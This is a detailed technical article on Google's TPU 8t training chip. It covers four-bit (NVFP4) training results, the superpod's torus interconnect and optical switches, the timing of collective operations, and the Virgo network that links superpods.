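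In its main 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Like the 8-billion-parameter model, it combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running state from token to token. With 16% of the linear layers in BF16, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, as Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates.

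The two models still had similar test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was slightly better at mathematics but worse at coding, where it scored 56.7% against the FP8 model's 59.5%. Nvidia suspects the coding gap is noise in the evaluation.

This experiment measured accuracy, not speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the company's next family of models, the earlier work only simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers to four bits and multiplying them in BF16. The new mixture-of-experts models used real FP4 arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe the two largest.

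Researchers also tried to improve the recipe in 2026. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared techniques from several groups and combined the best of them. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended the use of four-bit numbers to attention and the optimiser.

| Source | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Compared with | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 run | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
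| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | Larger test model (8 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | No full BF16 run | Not reported |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | Short BF16 branches | Under 0.4% on average |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 run | 0.84% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 1.2% |
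| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 0.81% |

The gaps are small, but they are larger than the variation between repeated runs. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated a run three times, the final training loss varied by at most about 0.06%.

The figure for Ultra, the largest model, is harder to interpret than the others because Nvidia never trained Ultra in BF16 from the start. Instead, it took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared their loss with that of the main run. Nvidia treats this as a stand-in for a full BF16 run because earlier models had recovered most of their lost accuracy after such a switch. But the copies started with weights from FP4 training, so the comparison doesn't rule out a lasting effect.

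Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, came after Nvidia sped up communication by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which rounded away small contributions from an auxiliary part of the model. Nvidia fixed it by going back to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32 sums. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. A branch trained in BF16 diverged too, so four-bit arithmetic at that point wasn't the cause, although earlier FP4 training could have contributed. Lowering the learning rate early avoided the problem, and Nvidia cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

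No recipe has yet worked at scale with every linear layer in FP4. Nvidia's 2025 models diverged unless some layers were kept in higher precision, and the last layers were the most sensitive. With the improved recipe from Agrusa and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model was stable with the last 15% of the network in BF16, but it diverged after 300 billion tokens with all layers in FP4. A short test would have missed the divergence. The ranking of the recipes in their larger model also didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

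Better techniques have narrowed the gap somewhat. Agrusa and colleagues replaced stochastic rounding with another unbiased method that has smaller errors, and let software choose between two scales for each block. Together with larger Hadamard transforms and other changes, this reduced the gap by 0.36 percentage points in the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.24 in the smaller one. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports that a correction called HCP cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%. The gap rose back to 0.91% when the last four layers were not kept in higher precision.

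Another way to narrow the gap is to finish the run in higher precision. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia switched the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, which cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. This put only about 6% of the run's arithmetic in BF16. Nvidia tried something similar with Super, switching a copy of the model to an eight-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the test scores didn't, so Nvidia used the four-bit recipe to the end for the final model.

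By the end of Super's training, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero, a side effect that can't be seen from the loss alone. In a smaller model trained both ways, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 because it rounded very small gradients to zero. The number of zeros returned to normal when Nvidia switched that model to BF16.

The penalty may shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a smaller gap for its larger model than for the 30-billion-parameter one. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found the same trend in models of 10 to 324 million parameters, though the gap never closed. It also found that E1M2, a format with evenly spaced values, stayed closer to BF16 than E2M1 did in models of up to 124 billion parameters. E2M1 may therefore not be the best choice for training.

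Most of this evidence, including all the runs beyond a trillion tokens, comes from Nvidia, which sells FP4 hardware. It shows that a very large model can train mostly in FP4 and still score well on tests, but it is less informative about Google's chip, whose version of FP4 may differ.

### What Google has disclosed

Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 8t's native FP4 doubles the MXU's throughput "while maintaining accuracy for large models", but they give no training results. They also don't specify the encoding, block size, scale format or rounding method. These details matter, since MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same E2M1 values but differed by a percentage point of loss in Nvidia's test.

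Google has published no FP8 or BF16 rate for the chip. As of May 2026, the newest chip in JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference*, a table of peak rates by number format, was Ironwood. If FP4 doubles throughput, the FP8 rate should be half the FP4 rate of 12.6 PFLOPS, or about 6.3 PFLOPS per chip and 60 exaflops per superpod. This estimate assumes that Google's doubling figure compares FP4 with FP8 on the same chip. A comparison with Ironwood would have given a factor of about 2.7, because Ironwood has no four-bit circuits and, according to xpu.pub, handles FP4 at its FP8 rate.

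heise online reports that a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i inference chips reaches 11.6 exaflops in FP8. That is 10.1 PFLOPS per chip, the same number that Google's chip table lists for FP4. Either the 8i is equally fast in both formats or one of the labels is wrong. If the 8t also ran FP8 at its FP4 rate, the figure of 6.3 PFLOPS for FP8 would be far too low. But FP4 would then not double throughput, so the lower figure fits Google's description of the 8t better.

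The BF16 rate is even less certain. Halving the estimated FP8 rate gives about 3.15 petaflops per chip, or 30 exaflops per superpod. Ironwood's BF16 rate is half its FP8 rate, and Google Cloud calls it the first TPU with native FP8. But JAX lists Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, at 920 teraflops in both formats, so a narrower format is faster only if the chip has circuits for it.

xpu.pub questions the use of FP4 for the headline figure because the format is less common in training than in inference. Nvidia quotes FP4 for training too, with a rating of 35 PFLOPS for its Rubin chip according to Tom's Hardware, but a rating doesn't show that customers train this way. Google has published evidence for eight-bit training on its own hardware. In Google's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*, the loss with FP8 closely follows the loss with BF16.

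At Hot Chips, Google acknowledged that not all functions map to FP4 and said the chip must therefore handle mixed-precision recipes efficiently, according to ServeTheHome. It credited this handling of mixed precision for the 8t's performance per watt, which is about twice Ironwood's. Google didn't say how much it uses each format in its own recipes.

The inferred rates allow a rough estimate of what mixed precision costs. Suppose that 85% of the matrix arithmetic is in FP4 and 15% in BF16, as if the layers that Nvidia keeps in BF16 did a proportional share of the work. The average peak rate would then be:

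1 / (0.85/12.6 + 0.15/3.15) ≈ 8.7 PFLOPS per chip

This average is 69% of the rated peak, or about 83 exaflops for a superpod, before any time lost to memory, communication or faults. The 15% of the arithmetic done in BF16 takes about 41% of the time. If FP8 replaced FP4 in the same recipe, the average would be 5.5 PFLOPS, so in this example FP4 makes the arithmetic about 1.6 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Computing attention products in BF16 would reduce the gain further. Replacing BF16 with FP8 while keeping FP4 for the rest would raise the average to about 11 PFLOPS.

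Communication benefits even less from four-bit arithmetic. In Nvidia's recipe, the chips still add up weight gradients in FP32, so switching the linear layers from FP8 to FP4 doesn't reduce this traffic. The switch does shorten the computation that can overlap with the traffic, which makes the training run depend more on the links between the chips.

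## How 9,600 chips are wired into one superpod

Each TPU 8t has six ICI links to neighbouring chips. In addition to computing, it forwards packets to chips further away. The layout of these links affects how much of the peak rate a job can use.

### From tray to superpod

Google mounts four TPU 8t chips on a tray. ServeTheHome reports that a superpod has 300 racks, which works out at 32 chips, or eight trays, per rack. Earlier racks held twice as many:

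| Machine | Chips | Racks of TPUs | Chips per rack | Cubes of 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 144 | 64 | 144 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 300 | 32 | 150, if Google kept the cube |

The cube is a block of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) explain in *TPU v4* that cubic blocks give a three-dimensional network the most bandwidth between its halves, which suggested blocks of 64 or 512 chips. A block of 64 chips fits comfortably into one rack with its host processors, while a block of 512 would have needed several racks.

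Since 300 racks is exactly two for each of 150 cubes, Google probably kept the cube and spread it over two racks. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) also models the 8t's network as 64-chip cubes, but it is a Purdue University paper that relies on Google's publications. Google may have split the cube to get more room. Makhija's slides on the Ironwood rack, *TPU Rack Overview* (2025), list rising power and crowded front-panel cabling as challenges.

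Makhija also lists 64 links on an Ironwood cube's circuit boards, 80 over copper cables, and 96 over optical fibres that leave the cube, 16 from each of its six faces. The board and copper links add up to 144, the number of links between neighbours in a 4 × 4 × 4 block, and 16 trays with four links each account for the 64 on the boards. If Google split the 8t's cube into two halves of 4 × 4 × 2 chips, 16 of the internal links would have to run between racks.

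A superpod of 150 such cubes would have 28,800 links, of which 21,600 would be electrical links inside cubes. The other 7,200 would be optical, each joining two of the fibres that leave the cubes. Keeping three quarters of the links electrical saves money because, according to Jouppi and colleagues' TPU v4 paper, optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones.

### Distances on the torus

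Each chip in the 3D torus has a position along three axes, X, Y and Z, and links to both of its neighbours on the ring along each axis.

Gupta and Mugazambi don't give the dimensions of the 8t's torus. *How to Think About TPUs* lists the older TPU v4 as 16 × 16 × 16 chips and v5p as 16 × 20 × 28, both the most compact shapes possible for their number of cubes. If the 8t follows the same pattern, its 150 cubes would be arranged as 5 × 5 × 6, or 20 × 20 × 24 chips. This shape is only an illustration, but it is useful for making estimates.

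The furthest chip on a ring is halfway round, so the longest route would be 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 hops. Without the links that close the rings, it would be 19 + 19 + 23 = 61 hops. Two random chips would be about 16 hops apart on average. Each hop typically takes about a microsecond, according to How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, so the first data would take roughly 32 microseconds to reach the furthest chip.

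Packets normally travel along X first, then Y, then Z, which prevents deadlock. A chip sends a packet only when the next chip has free buffer space, so without this order, four packets going round a square could each wait for space that the next one occupies. The fixed order prevents this cycle because no packet turns from Y back to X. Packets on a ring could still block each other in the same way. Green and colleagues note that Google avoids this with datelines, which are points on the rings where packets move to a separate set of buffers.

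### Switching with mirrors

The wiring inside a cube is fixed, but the fibres from its faces go to optical circuit switches (OCSes), which can connect them in different ways. Light enters an OCS through one fibre, reflects off tiny movable mirrors and leaves through another fibre. Software changes the connection by tilting the mirrors.

An ordinary network switch turns the light into electrical signals, reads each packet's address and sends the packet on. An OCS only reflects the light with mirrors, so it needs little power, but every packet from a fibre goes to the same place until the mirrors move. In TPU v4, the entire optical system, including fibres and transceivers, accounted for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power.

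TPU v4 has 48 of these switches, one for each of the 16 link positions on a face and each of the three axes. Each X-axis switch receives the fibres from one link position on both X faces of every cube. To form a ring of eight chips across cubes A and B, the switch connects the right face of A to the left face of B, and the right face of B to the left face of A. To split the ring into two rings of four, it connects each cube's right face to its own left face. The other 15 X-axis switches do the same.

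With 64 cubes, each TPU v4 switch needs 128 ports, and Google's Palomar switch has 136, including eight spares. If the 8t keeps the 64-chip cube, its superpod has 150 cubes, and the same layout would need 300 ports per switch, so the 8t must use larger switches or more of them.

### Slices and spare cubes

Jobs that don't need a whole superpod run on a slice. With TPU v3, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait until 256 adjacent chips were idle. From v4 onwards, the scheduler could take any four idle cubes and connect them through the switches.

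*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google starts a job on TPU v4. The user requests a shape, and if it is larger than one cube, each side must be a multiple of four chips. Google's scheduler, Borg, picks the cubes, and a second program tilts the mirrors. After a health check, a software library writes the forwarding tables, which specify where each chip sends packets. The compiler then builds the program for that shape.

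The mirrors move in milliseconds, but reconfiguring the torus takes about ten seconds, according to Lockwood's online notes on TPU v4. That delay is negligible for a long training run, which keeps the same layout throughout. The run also has its links to itself, so traffic from other jobs can't slow it down.

A slice's shape affects training speed and how far data must travel between chips. A slice of 512 chips can be arranged as 8 × 8 × 8, with a longest route of 12 hops, or as 4 × 4 × 32, with a longest route of 20 hops. The longer shape may suit a model whose layers are spread along a line of chips. In Google's TPU v4 examples, changing both the slice's shape and how the model was split made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast. Slices smaller than a cube have no closed rings, which typically doubles communication time.

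ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips that the 8t supports slices of any size or shape. That may not include a slice spanning the whole superpod, because earlier machines limited job size. For example, Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists a pod size of 8,960 chips but a maximum job size of 6,144.

The switches also let Google replace faulty hardware without moving cables. If a chip fails in TPU v4, software takes its whole cube out of service, because the wiring inside the cube can't change. The switches then connect a healthy cube in its place. The slice keeps its shape, so the job can resume from its last saved state. ServeTheHome describes a similar procedure for the 8t, with a spare "node" replacing the bad chip. A job that uses all 9,600 chips would have no spare cube unless Google installs extra ones.

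Google can also start using a machine before it is complete. It couldn't use a TPU v3 machine until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place, but it could use each v4 cube as soon as that cube's chips and cables had passed their tests.

### An all-gather on a ring

The time a collective operation takes depends on the bandwidth of each link. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* labels Ironwood's 1,200 GB/s per chip "bidirectional", which confirms that Google's ICI figures add both directions together. Each of the 8t's six links can therefore carry 200 GB/s in each direction.

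Suppose 20 chips on a ring each hold a different 50 MB piece of a 1 GB weight matrix, and all of them need the whole matrix. In the first step, every chip sends its piece to both neighbours. In each later step, it passes on the pieces it has just received. The table follows chip 0, with the chips numbered round the ring:

| Step | Pieces that arrive at chip 0 | Data on chip 0 | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
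| Start | Its own | 50 MB | 0 |
| 1 | From chips 1 and 19 | 150 MB | 0.25 ms |
| 2 | From chips 2 and 18 | 250 MB | 0.5 ms |
| 3 to 8 | Two more per step | 850 MB | 2 ms |
| 9 | From chips 9 and 11 | 950 MB | 2.25 ms |
| 10 | Half of chip 10's piece from each side | 1,000 MB | 2.375 ms |

The whole all-gather takes about 2.4 milliseconds. In general, for *V* bytes on a ring of *N* chips, the time is:

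*T* = (*V* / *W*) × (*N* − 1) / *N*

Here *W* is the combined rate of the chip's two links on the ring, 400 GB/s for the 8t. The length of the ring hardly affects the time, because adding chips adds steps but makes each piece smaller. With 60 chips, the same all-gather would take just under 2.5 milliseconds. If the ring were broken, the chips at the two ends would have to receive everything through one link, and the all-gather would take 4.75 milliseconds.

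The formula doesn't work for small transfers, because each hop takes about a microsecond however little data it carries. At 200 GB/s, a link can send 200 kB in that time, so below about 4 MB on this ring, the delay per hop limits the speed. The formula is fairly realistic for larger transfers. How To Scale Your Model reports that an all-gather on TPU v5e reached about 95% of the rated link bandwidth.

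Software can also use all three axes at once by splitting the data into parts and sending each part around the axes in a different order. The combined rate is then 1,200 GB/s, so each of the 9,600 chips could receive the full 1 GB in about 0.83 milliseconds.

An all-reduce takes twice as long as an all-gather because it first performs a reduce-scatter, in which partial sums travel round the ring, and then an all-gather. On the 20-chip ring, an all-reduce of 1 GB would take about 4.8 milliseconds.

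### Dividing a model along the axes

Engineers split training over many chips in several ways, and each produces different traffic:

| Method | What each chip has | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All the weights, some of the examples | Weight gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A share of the weights, some of the examples | Weights before each layer, then gradients |
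| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | Token values and partial sums within each layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Token values between one group of layers and the next |

On a torus, each parallelism method can have its own axis, so its collectives run on closed rings and don't compete with those of the other methods. TPU v4 users typically put data parallelism on one axis and split the model's matrices along the other two.

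Tensor parallelism is the most demanding on the network, because a layer can't start or finish until the chips have exchanged data. Software can hide the traffic of fully sharded data parallelism more easily, for example by fetching the next layer's weights while the chip works on the current layer. Pipeline parallelism sends little data, usually over a single hop, but chips at the start and end of the pipeline sit idle part of the time. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calls pipelining less essential on TPUs than on GPUs because so many TPUs share fast links.

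As an example, take a slice of 4 × 40 × 60 chips, which also uses 150 cubes. The four chips along X split each matrix between them, and the other two axes handle fully sharded data parallelism. Suppose each group of four chips processes 8,192 tokens, with 8,192 numbers per token and 32,768 in the middle of the feed-forward part. If the links carry BF16 numbers, one forward pass through the feed-forward part takes:

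| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Exchanging token values and partial sums along X | 0.50 ms |
| Gathering weights along Y and Z | 0.34 ms |
| Arithmetic at the estimated BF16 rate of 3.15 PFLOPS | 0.70 ms |
| Arithmetic at the FP4 peak of 12.6 PFLOPS | 0.17 ms |

In BF16, the arithmetic takes longer than either exchange, so good software could run most of the communication during the arithmetic. In FP4, the exchange along X alone takes almost three times as long as the arithmetic, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Sending numbers with fewer bits would help, but partial sums generally need more precision than FP4 provides.

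Another remedy is to drop tensor parallelism and give each chip more tokens, because sending the weights and gradients takes the same time however many tokens the chip processes. By the book's rule, the minimum number of tokens per chip is the arithmetic rate divided by the link bandwidth. With all three axes and BF16 traffic, this is about 2,600 tokens per 8t for BF16 arithmetic and 10,500 for FP4, so a full superpod at the FP4 peak would need about 100 million tokens per batch. The book gives DeepSeek-V2's batch as about 40 million tokens and says that larger batches bring diminishing returns. Training one copy of a model across a whole superpod at close to the FP4 peak would therefore require narrower formats on the links as well as in the MXU.

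### Where the torus is slow

A ring collective moves data only between neighbours, so all the links work at once and no packet takes a long route. Mixture-of-experts models also need all-to-all exchanges, in which each chip sends different data to every other chip. A packet that travels 16 hops takes up capacity on 16 links.

The longest axis of a 20 × 20 × 24 torus is the bottleneck. An average packet makes six hops along a 24-chip ring, so a chip's 400 GB/s on that axis supports only about 67 GB/s of its own traffic. The bisection bandwidth, the data rate between two halves of the network at its narrowest cut, leads to the same figure. A cut through the 24-chip rings crosses 800 links, which carry 160 TB/s in each direction. Each of the 4,800 chips on one side sends half its data across the cut, so each can send about 67 GB/s in total.

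| Slice | Chips | Longest route | Upper limit on all-to-all traffic per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 hops | 400 GB/s |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 12 hops | 200 GB/s |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 24 hops | 100 GB/s |
| 20 × 20 × 24 | 9,600 | 32 hops | 67 GB/s |
| 4 × 40 × 60 | 9,600 | 52 hops | 27 GB/s |

For traffic spread evenly over the superpod, the ICI would thus give each chip only slightly more bandwidth than the 50 GB/s it has for reaching other superpods. The last row also shows that a long, thin slice is bad for all-to-all exchanges, though it is good for ring collectives. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* shows a similar contrast between the two kinds of traffic, with 1.1 PB/s of all-reduce bandwidth per pod but only 24 TB/s of bisection bandwidth.

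If each chip has 8,192 tokens and sends each one to eight experts as 8,192 BF16 numbers, it sends about 1.07 GB per layer. This would take 16 milliseconds across the whole superpod, but 2.7 milliseconds within a separate 64-chip torus. The results must then be sent back. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep a token's possible experts on a small group of nearby chips, although each of those chips must then store more of the experts' weights.

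The optical switches can also connect a slice as a twisted torus, in which some of the links that close the rings return to a different line of chips. This shortens the longest routes. On TPU v4, it raised all-to-all throughput by 63% on slices of 4 × 4 × 8 chips and by 31% on 4 × 8 × 8. In a November 2022 sample, 86% of the slices that could use a twist did. The twist works only if the longer sides are exactly twice the shorter ones, so the largest such slice in a 9,600-chip superpod would be 16 × 16 × 32, with 8,192 chips.

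Green and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the optical connections, while keeping the cubes' fixed wiring. In simulations of up to 8,192 chips, all-to-all exchanges ran about 1.6 times as fast as on the best torus. All-gathers and all-reduces hardly changed, because a torus already runs them at close to the maximum speed.

They also simulated training on 256 chips, using figures from TPU v5p. A mixture-of-experts model trained 10% faster than on an ordinary torus, and a recommendation model trained 30% faster, though the recommendation model's gain was only 7% over a twisted torus. A dense language model, which uses all its weights for every token, trained no faster. They expect larger gains on bigger machines, where the torus limits all-to-all traffic more. But they assumed that every expert receives the same number of tokens, which isn't guaranteed in real models.

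These results help explain why Google kept the torus for training. It suits the collectives that dominate dense-model training, and Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as highly efficient for that training's neighbour-to-neighbour traffic. Each chip also needs only six links, regardless of the machine's size. The 8i's Boardfly network has shorter routes, but it joins at most 1,152 chips. The case for the torus is less clear for mixture-of-experts training, and Google has published no all-to-all measurements for the 8t.

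### What "shared memory" means

The superpod's two petabytes of "shared" memory are the combined HBM of 9,600 chips, each with its own 216 GB. Google has used "shared" this way for years. In a talk on TPU v4, Jouppi and Swing (2023) described 4,096 chips as "sharing" their HBM.

The term has some basis. Zu and colleagues explain that any chip in a TPU v4 pod can read or write the memory of any other without involving the host processors. The compiler can therefore treat the slice as a single system with distributed memory, but it has to plan each transfer and copy the data to the chip that will use it.

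An 8t can read data much faster from its own memory than from other chips. It reads its own HBM at 6,528 GB/s, but it can receive only 200 GB/s from a neighbour over one link, about 33 times less. With all six links busy, it can receive 1,200 GB/s. A chip could read all of its own memory in 33 milliseconds, but reading the whole superpod's memory over all six links would take about 29 minutes.

The large total memory is still useful because software can split a model across many chips. If training takes about 16.6 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, as in the NVFP4 example, one chip has room for about 13 billion parameters and a superpod for about 125 trillion. These figures don't allow for the intermediate values of the forward pass. With plain data parallelism, every chip stores its own copy of the model, so the limit stays at about 13 billion parameters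 regardless of the number of chips.

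## Linking superpods together and feeding them data

The largest training runs need more chips than one superpod contains. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 superpods in several data centres. Earlier TPU superpods communicated with each other over Google's general data centre network, as ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips. For the TPU 8t, Google built a dedicated network called Virgo.

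### How Virgo connects the chips

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) divides the system into three networks. The ICI connects chips within a superpod, and Virgo connects chips in different superpods. Jupiter, Google's general-purpose network, connects the racks to storage and ordinary servers, and also carries traffic between sites. Google can upgrade each network without disrupting the other two.

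Training traffic differs from ordinary cloud traffic because chips working on the same step tend to finish computing together, then send their results in simultaneous bursts that fill the links for less than a millisecond. General-purpose networks usually handle these bursts poorly because, as StorageReview explains, their upper layers have less capacity than all the servers below could use at once. That saves money when most servers are sending little data, but in training one late transfer can delay a whole collective. Virgo is non-blocking, which means its upper layer has enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed at the same time.

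Virgo has only two layers of switches. Each switch in the lower layer uses half its ports for chips and the other half for switches in the upper layer. If every switch has *k* ports, an upper switch can reach *k* lower switches with *k*/2 chips each, so the network can join *k*²/2 chips:

| Ports per switch | Chips in a two-layer network |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 |
| 256 | 32,768 |
| 512 | 131,072 |
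| 1,024 | 524,288 |

Joining 134,400 chips this way takes switches with about 520 ports. Google uses high-radix switches, which have many ports, but Siman-Tov and Singh don't say how many. With two layers, a packet passes through at most three switches, compared with five in a three-layer network. Google says Virgo's latency when the network isn't busy is 40% lower than the previous generation's.

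Virgo also consists of several planes, which are parallel networks with their own switches and control software. Each chip spreads its traffic over all the planes, so a fault in one reduces the chip's bandwidth but doesn't disconnect it. Planes make large two-layer networks easier to build. For example, a switch with a total capacity of 102.4 Tb/s could have 256 ports at 400 Gb/s or 1,024 ports at 100 Gb/s. With four times as many ports per switch, each two-layer plane could reach 16 times as many chips.

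Google may have done something like this. PulseAugur's *Google unveils TPUv8t and Virgo network architecture* reposts a thread in which SemiAnalysis describes 100 Gb/s connections between the switches of each plane, with some links doubled to keep the network non-blocking. If each chip also has one 100 Gb/s link to each plane, there are four planes, and losing one plane would leave each chip with three quarters of its bandwidth.

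### Checking Google's figures

SemiAnalysis puts the full network at 14 superpods, which fits Google's rounded figure of 134,000 chips. The other totals follow from that:

| Google's figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 134,000 chips | 14 × 9,600 | 134,400 chips |
| 1.7K exaflops | 134,400 × 12.6 PFLOPS | 1,693 EFLOPS in FP4 |
| 47 Pb/s of bisection bandwidth | 47 Pb/s ÷ 134,400 | 350 Gb/s per chip |

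Google's 47 Pb/s bandwidth figure must count both directions. If half the chips sent data to the other half at 400 Gb/s each, one-way traffic would be 26.9 Pb/s. Traffic in both directions would total 53.8 Pb/s, about 14% more than Google's figure. Google hasn't explained the difference.

Gupta and Mugazambi write that the network delivers over 1.7K exaflops "with near-linear scaling performance". Multiplying one chip's peak by the number of chips gives 1,693 exaflops, so their figure is roughly the total under perfectly linear scaling, not a measurement of how well the chips work together.

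Some reports get the units wrong. Tom's Hardware gives the bandwidth as 47 petabytes per second, which is eight times too high and would require each chip's link to run at seven times its rated speed. i-SCOOP gives the computing speed as over 1.6 million exaflops, about a thousand times too high.

### Adding up gradients across 14 superpods

The simplest way to use several superpods is data parallelism, with one copy of the model on each superpod. The superpods add up their gradients at the end of every step. Virgo is much slower than the ICI, so software uses a hierarchical all-reduce, which does as much of the addition as possible inside each superpod before adding across superpods.

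Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, for a total of 2 TB. A reduce-scatter over the ICI first adds up the gradients within each superpod and leaves each chip with a different 1/9,600 of the sum, or 208 MB. Each chip then does an all-reduce over Virgo with the 13 chips that have the same part in the other superpods. All 9,600 of these groups work at the same time. In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends 13/14 of its data twice, so at 50 GB/s the exchange takes:

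2 × (13/14) × 208 MB / 50 GB/s ≈ 7.7 ms

Each chip can now update its share of the parameters, and the chips gather the new weights over the ICI when they need them.

If every chip instead sent the full 2 TB of gradients over Virgo, the exchange would take 74 seconds. The first stage can also be slow, because a chip that computes gradients for the whole model has to pass 2 TB through its ICI links, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 1,200 GB/s. Splitting the model's matrices among several chips shortens this time, because each chip then produces only some of the gradients.

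Exchanging two-byte gradients between superpods would take 8.8 ms at the 350 Gb/s implied by Google's bisection figure. Four-byte gradients, which Nvidia's FP4 recipe uses, would take about 15.5 ms at 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s). Google says Virgo gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation, so at a quarter of 50 GB/s, the two-byte exchange would take 31 ms.

*Gemma* (2024) describes a smaller version of this method. Google trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods of 256 TPU v5e chips. Inside each pod, it split the model 16 ways and the data 16 ways, then combined the results from the pods over the data centre network.

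### Hiding the exchange behind arithmetic

Much of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so its gradients are ready first and can cross Virgo while the chips work on earlier layers. Only the gradients of the first few layers are sure to arrive after the computation has finished. The exchange also doesn't compete for links with collectives inside the superpod, because Virgo and the ICI are separate networks.

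The time available for overlap depends on the batch size and the number of chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because each of the three matrix products described earlier needs a multiplication and an addition. The table gives the arithmetic time at the FP4 peak, excluding attention scores, for a trillion parameters and a batch of 40 million tokens, as in the DeepSeek-V2 example. It covers a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token.

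| Superpods | Tokens per chip | Arithmetic, dense model | Arithmetic, mixture of experts | Exchange between superpods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,167 | 1,984 ms | 198 ms | None |
| 14 | 298 | 142 ms | 14 ms | 7.7 ms |
| 104 | 40 | 19 ms | 1.9 ms | 8.3 ms |

With 14 superpods, the dense model's backward pass takes about 94 ms, which leaves plenty of time to exchange gradients. The mixture-of-experts model's backward pass takes only about 9 ms because it does a tenth of the arithmetic, but the model still has a trillion gradients to exchange. Real runs compute more slowly than the peak, which gives them more time to overlap the exchange with computation but also makes each step longer.

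The last row has close to a million chips. Adding superpods hardly changes the exchange time, but it keeps reducing the arithmetic each chip does. In the mixture-of-experts case, the chips would spend most of the step waiting for gradients, even if every link between superpods ran at Virgo's full speed. A larger batch would give each chip more work, but with diminishing returns. Scaling to a million chips therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the network.

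### One program on many superpods

Engineers write the training program in JAX, and Google's Pathways software runs it across the superpods. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pathways* that JAX alone could not then go beyond a single TPU pod. Every host processor ran a copy of the same program, and the chips exchanged data only through collectives on the ICI. Pathways can replace the part of JAX that runs the program, so the same code can use chips in several pods.

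With Pathways, a single Python process controls the whole job. It requests a set of virtual chips in a particular arrangement, and a resource manager assigns physical chips to them. Pathways then determines which data has to move between groups of chips, and sends it over the ICI inside a pod and the data centre network between pods. If a chip becomes unavailable, the manager can assign another without changes to the user's program.

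A TPU runs one program at a time and can't interrupt it, so if one chip started collective A while its partner started collective B, each would wait forever for the other. To prevent this, Pathways has a scheduler for each pod that starts related work on all the chips in the same order.

Central control could easily become a bottleneck. Messages from a distant controller typically take about ten times as long to arrive as those from a chip's own host. Pathways hides this delay by sending out instructions before the data they need is ready. It also keeps its plan of the job small by representing each step of the program as a single item. If two steps each ran on thousands of chips, a plan that tracked each chip separately could have millions of connections between them.

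Barham and colleagues tested the system on up to 2,048 TPU cores. It was as fast as running a copy of the program on every host, and throughput was similar when they split a language model between two groups of chips connected only by the data centre network. Google has since used it for much larger jobs, including training Gemini Ultra, where a single Python process controlled the whole run.

### The million-chip claim

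Vahdat wrote in April 2026 that Virgo, JAX and Pathways together allow "near-linear scaling" to as many as a million chips, all working as "a single logical cluster". Linear scaling would mean that ten times as many chips do ten times as much useful work. One Virgo network can join 134,400 chips, so a million chips, or about 104 superpods, would need eight networks. Enns (2026) explains in *What's new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next '26* that Pathways and JAX would connect these networks. Google also offers Virgo for Nvidia's GPUs.

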